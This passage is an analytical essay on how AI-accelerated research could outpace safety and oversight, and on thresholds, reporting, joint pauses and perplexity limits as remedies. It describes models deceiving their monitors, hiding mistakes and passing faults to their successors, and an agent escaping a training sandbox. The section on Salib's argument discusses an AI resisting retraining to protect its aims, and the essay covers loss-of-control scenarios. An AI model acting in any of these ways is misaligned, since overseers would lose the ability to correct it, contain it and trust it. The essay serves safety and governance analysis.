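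Some results from 2026 fit this view. Forecasters and bots that read the same news and saw the same prices got nearly the same scores. In the persuasion experiments, the number of words that fit into a conversation mattered more than any difference in skill at choosing them.

The idea that a mind's environment limits its ability fits chess and mathematics badly. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a far poorer environment than a grandmaster's and still became stronger than any person. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof as soon as a system writes it. In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the exponent for multiplying matrices is 9/4, a value that people had sought for more than half a century. One mind can also get far more than another out of the same environment, as humans did compared with chimpanzees.

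Chollet's limit therefore seems to constrain progress much more where feedback is slow or expensive, as with new drugs and robot hands, than where a computer can supply it. An AI company can also change the environment by buying sensors, building laboratories and letting its systems run thousands of experiments at once. This raises the limit, but only as fast as the company can build, however fast its AI thinks.

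Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument from achievement to power. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on AI's power are external, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that becomes ten times as capable doesn't automatically gain a bank account, a factory or permission to prescribe medicine. But people can lift these limits, unlike Landauer's limit, and a more useful or persuasive system gives them more reason to do so.

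## Deciding which dangers need only speed

Mathematical and physical limits rule out some feared outcomes but not others. The table sorts these outcomes by the minimum each requires.

| Feared outcome | The least it requires | Would ceilings prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and law fall far behind AI | Faster progress | No |
| A lead of months becomes a large gap in capability | Faster progress | No |
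| A dangerous ability arrives before anyone has seen a milder form of it | Faster progress | No |
| A fault in one system's aims passes to its successors | AI that does much of the building, while speed leaves less time to catch the fault | No |
| Attackers find software flaws faster than defenders can fix them | AI above human level at some tasks | Only if the ceiling on those tasks is near human level |
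| People lose control of AI systems that resist them | AI above human level at some tasks, with access to money, networks or machines | Only if the ceiling on those tasks is near human level |
| An AI defeats every possible defence, however well people prepare | AI without practical limit | Yes |

Only the last row depends on the claim of unlimited superiority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people can lose control of AI that does not surpass them in every field if it runs in enough places or makes important enough decisions.

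They also warn against assuming that serious harm would lead to extinction. People live in many places and can adapt, so an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. The table shows what could start a disaster, but its severity would depend on many other things. One of the worst outcomes they consider, a permanent loss of human influence over the future, might not need speed. It could happen gradually, as people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

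### A decade of progress in a year

Suppose AI made progress ten times as fast as before, and the pace then stayed the same. Ten years of progress would take one year. This would happen without an intelligence explosion, because later gains would come no faster than earlier ones, and without raising any ceiling on performance. Perfect players would still draw at noughts and crosses, for example.

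Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about ten weeks. All of it could have happened between two meetings of a parliamentary committee that met every three months.

A tenfold speed-up is far more than the rough doubling METR estimated for Anthropic's pace. By Amdahl's law, it would also be possible only if less than a tenth of the work stayed at its old speed. At twice the old pace, a decade of progress takes five years. The dangers that need only speed are smaller at that pace than at ten times the old one, but they remain.

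### Safety research and law fall behind

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities might outpace safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to respond. If a legislature takes three years to pass a law, AI normally makes three years of progress in that time, but at ten times the pace it would make 30 years of progress.

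Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. Safeguards may have room to spare, so a growing gap isn't dangerous in itself. Suppose AI's capability stands at 50 and people could safely control a system at 70. If capability grows by 10 a year and control by 6, the margin of 20 lasts five years. With yearly growth of 100 and 20 instead, it lasts three months. These numbers only illustrate how quickly a comfortable margin can vanish, since no one has a common unit for capability and control.

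Outside oversight is already slow compared with AI development. METR's review of the risks from automated research covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 and came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. At ten times the ordinary pace, AI would make about three years of ordinary progress in that time. Fixing problems can also take longer than finding them. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding flaws to patching them.

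AI speeds up safety research too. Anthropic's agents did much better than two human researchers on the problem of supervising a strong model with a weak one. If safety and capability research sped up equally, safety would not fall behind. Equal speedup is plausible for safety problems that a computer can score. It is less plausible for questions such as whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test, because nobody has a reliable list of right answers. Faster research also doesn't speed up legal processes. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence doesn't allow an election to be held sooner than the constitution permits.

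### A lead of months becomes a large gap

Suppose two companies both improve by 10 points a year on a capability index, and one is six months, or 5 points, behind. The leader then reaches a level at which AI makes its research ten times as fast. The rival reaches that level six months later and gets the same speed-up, but by then the leader has gained another 50 points. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 50. For comparison, the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 was 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

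A gap of that size could let one company or government dominate the others, which is why Ord thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. The limited evidence so far suggests that companies' paces may differ, but it doesn't show that a lasting gap has opened. METR found a larger acceleration for Anthropic alone than for all developers together, and Google DeepMind reported no acceleration.

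A lead also shrinks as staff change jobs, researchers publish, and spies steal the leader's methods. A rival that learned those methods after one month instead of six would face a gap of about 8 points instead of 50. Anthropic seems to take this seriously, since it redacted much of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. Such secrecy protects a lead but also hides the evidence outsiders need to judge its size. Even a lead of a few weeks may be long enough to do something irreversible, such as breaking into a rival's computers.

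### Warning signs come too late

People often learn about a technology's dangers from early versions that do limited damage. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would remove this opportunity. Suppose a model that is 5 points short of being able to deceive its monitors makes clumsy attempts that they notice. If models improve by 10 points a year, the company has six months between the clumsy attempts and the successful ones, but if they improve by 100 points a year, it has only 18 days. At the faster rate, if the company releases a model every three months, each is 25 points better than the last, and the public may never see the clumsy version.

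Early warnings do change how companies act. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A company doesn't have to wait for a release to test a model. It can test partly trained models, and automated tests can run every day. If it tests once per point of capability instead of once per quarter, it will see the clumsy attempts however fast capability grows. This works for dangers that a test can reveal in hours, but not for harms that appear only after millions of people have used a system for months, such as a gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on it. Frequent internal tests also leave the public uninformed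 unless the company publishes the results.

### Faults pass to the successors

The fourth danger depends less on speed than on who does the building. It could happen like this:

1. A model has a rare fault, such as a tendency to hide its mistakes.
2. The model writes training examples for its successor, along with some of the code and tests.
3. The successor learns the fault from the examples, and the tests miss it because the same model wrote them.
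4. The successor does the same for the next model, with more ability to hide the fault.

Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare misalignment compounds, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Ord adds that a single AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

Whether a fault spreads depends on the same kind of threshold as Burtsev's reproduction number. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks and each generation makes the fault 1.5 times as common. After ten generations it affects about 0.6 percent of tasks, and after 20 about a third. People would have two decades to notice this trend if each generation took a year, but only two years if each took five weeks. If better checks halved the fault's frequency in every generation, the multiplier would fall to 0.75 and the fault would die out.

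Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits can pass between models through data that looks harmless. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The trait generally did not pass between models with different origins. This is good evidence that one model can inherit a trait from another, but a preference for owls is much simpler than a hidden aim, and the experiment doesn't show that faults grow from one generation to the next.

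Better models may also catch faults that people miss. Anthropic found that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But it would have missed the rest, and a reviewer with the same fault as the code's author may overlook the changes that matter most. A company could reduce this risk by using reviewers from a different line of models and having people choose the tests.

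### When slow physical steps protect people

An AI that needed factories, robots or new drugs to cause harm would have to wait for them like anyone else. People could notice the orders for equipment and intervene. This protection applies to many of the more elaborate AI takeover scenarios.

Slow physical steps don't protect people in three situations. First, some harms need no physical step, because an AI can break into computers or persuade people through existing networks. Second, companies may build the necessary factories and robots for ordinary commercial reasons, so nothing looks suspicious. Anthropic expects that robotics might quickly follow recursive self-improvement in software. Third, sometimes the defenders are the ones delayed. A hospital may have to wait weeks to install a patch on its equipment, while an attacker can exploit the flaw as soon as an AI finds it.

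A delay also helps only if someone acts during it. If a government takes a year to recognise a danger and another year to respond, an 18-month construction project doesn't give it enough time.

### Salib's argument that AI may not want to improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI could have the same reason to fear its successor that people have to fear AI:

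1. An AI able to improve itself is probably also able to understand the risks of doing so.
2. It can't be sure that a more capable successor will share its aims, because nobody knows how to guarantee that.
3. A successor with different aims could defeat or replace it.
4. So an AI that cares about its aims has a strong reason not to build one.

Suppose an AI could achieve 40 percent of its aims by itself, 90 percent through a successor that shared them, and nothing through a successor with different aims. It should build the successor only if it is at least 44 percent confident that the successor would share its aims, since 0.44 × 90 is about 40. An AI that was 30 percent confident would not build one, so the series of successors would end there.

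Competition weakens this protection. If another company's AI will overtake this one anyway and leave it with only 10 percent of what it wants, building a successor makes sense at 11 percent confidence. AI companies face a similar incentive today, and many of their leaders build systems they describe as dangerous.

The protection also fails if the AI finds a reliable way to pass on its aims. It could then improve itself without putting those aims at risk, but that would help people only if the aims were good for them. An AI without lasting aims would have no such reason to hesitate. And an AI may not have a choice, because the company decides what to train and can divide the work among many copies that each see only a small part.

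Salib's argument could still hold even though Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, including work on its successors. Current models may lack the kind of aims the argument requires, or may not consider how their work affects those aims. Hesitation would also have a drawback, because an AI that refused to build a successor in order to protect its aims would have the same reason to resist retraining. Anthropic hopes instead that models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI the aims people intend.

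### Company thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, a company meets it when two things are true:

- It observes or expects progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

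Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR had found it plausible that the July models were already past the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks, based on METR's later assessment, that Anthropic has already crossed the twofold threshold. METR's estimate that the pace has roughly doubled supports this view, but its baseline was the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered, which could have been higher.

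A threshold of this kind assumes that the company can measure its own acceleration before the danger arrives, but the measurement is too imprecise to show exactly when the threshold is crossed. METR's main analysis gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty stayed in proportion, a company that waited until the whole interval was above 2 would respond late, at an estimate of about 2.5, while one that acted when the top of the interval reached 2 would respond at about 1.4.

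The company's wording can also matter when its estimate is close to the threshold. Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but according to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly twofold would have been more informative. An outside body could make the threshold more reliable by setting the required response in advance and deciding when a company has crossed the threshold.

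### Public reporting

If companies reported their generation times, as Ord proposes, outsiders would have an early sign that rounds were getting shorter. The figures would be most useful alongside the gain from each round. If rounds went from six months to three but each gained half as much, progress would be no faster. Companies would also need a common definition of a round, since otherwise one might count from the start of research and another from the start of training.

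Such reporting can reveal changes that outsiders could not otherwise see, as OpenAI's publication of its pretraining results did. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used the company's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's code. The measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where the company stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In September 2026, Anthropic also proposed ways to monitor the speed of AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Reporting doesn't slow anything down by itself. It depends on the figures being honest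 and on somebody with the power to act watching them.

### A verifiable joint slowdown

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes this kind of pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a certain capability.

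Anthropic writes that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. A pause by one company would be possible immediately, but would mainly change which company was in front. A joint pause needs much more:

- Leading developers in several countries must stop under the same conditions.
- Each must be able to check that the others have stopped.
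- The agreement must specify what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

Anthropic cites the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly kept training could take the lead. If five developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five complied would be only 59 percent.

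Better algorithms make it harder to check compliance with a limit on computing power. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years, and inspectors who looked only for the largest data centres would miss it. A lasting agreement would therefore have to lower its limit as algorithms improved, or also restrict research on them.

### Limiting capability by perplexity

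In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, to preserve human control while AI development continues. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

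One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and companies would agree not to train models below it until they had met the safety conditions.

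Where the limit is set matters a great deal, and Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify this, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first proposal, but a limit without a number can't restrain anyone. In the logarithmic units of OpenAI's published data, a limit 0.1 below the present value would have allowed about four and a half years of progress at the old rate, but would allow about eight months at the 2026 rate.

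Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but raises these objections to using it as a limit:

- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** Perplexity doesn't measure reinforcement learning, which explains much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.
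- **It is easy to game.** A company could make a capable model look weaker than it is.
- **It would change how companies train models.** They would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. As Lorica notes in summarising Kaplan's reply, they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming the limit. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing one would be infinite, and it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would have to read the company's training code and data to find subtler ones.

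Unused progress is a larger problem. Suppose a limit holds for two years while algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year. When the limit ends, companies can apply a ninefold gain at once. At about 7 index points per tripling, that is a jump of about 14 points, nearly as large as the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. The limit would have given people two more years, but it would also have created a jump that makes warning signs easy to miss. Lifting the limit gradually would help, unless someone had stolen the new methods or a company broke the agreement.

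Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a starting point, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think the time gained is valuable and that companies could close loopholes later. But they consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems under the same perplexity limit. They would prefer to limit algorithmic progress in pretraining as well.

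A limit on perplexity restricts how capable a model may be, whereas most of the dangers at the start of this section come from how fast capability rises. Ord mentions a more direct remedy, a limit on how much capability may increase each month. If the limit were 2 index points, a company whose new model was 10 points better would have to wait five months before using it. The rule would have to cover use inside the company as well as public release, because a model can help build its successor before it is released.
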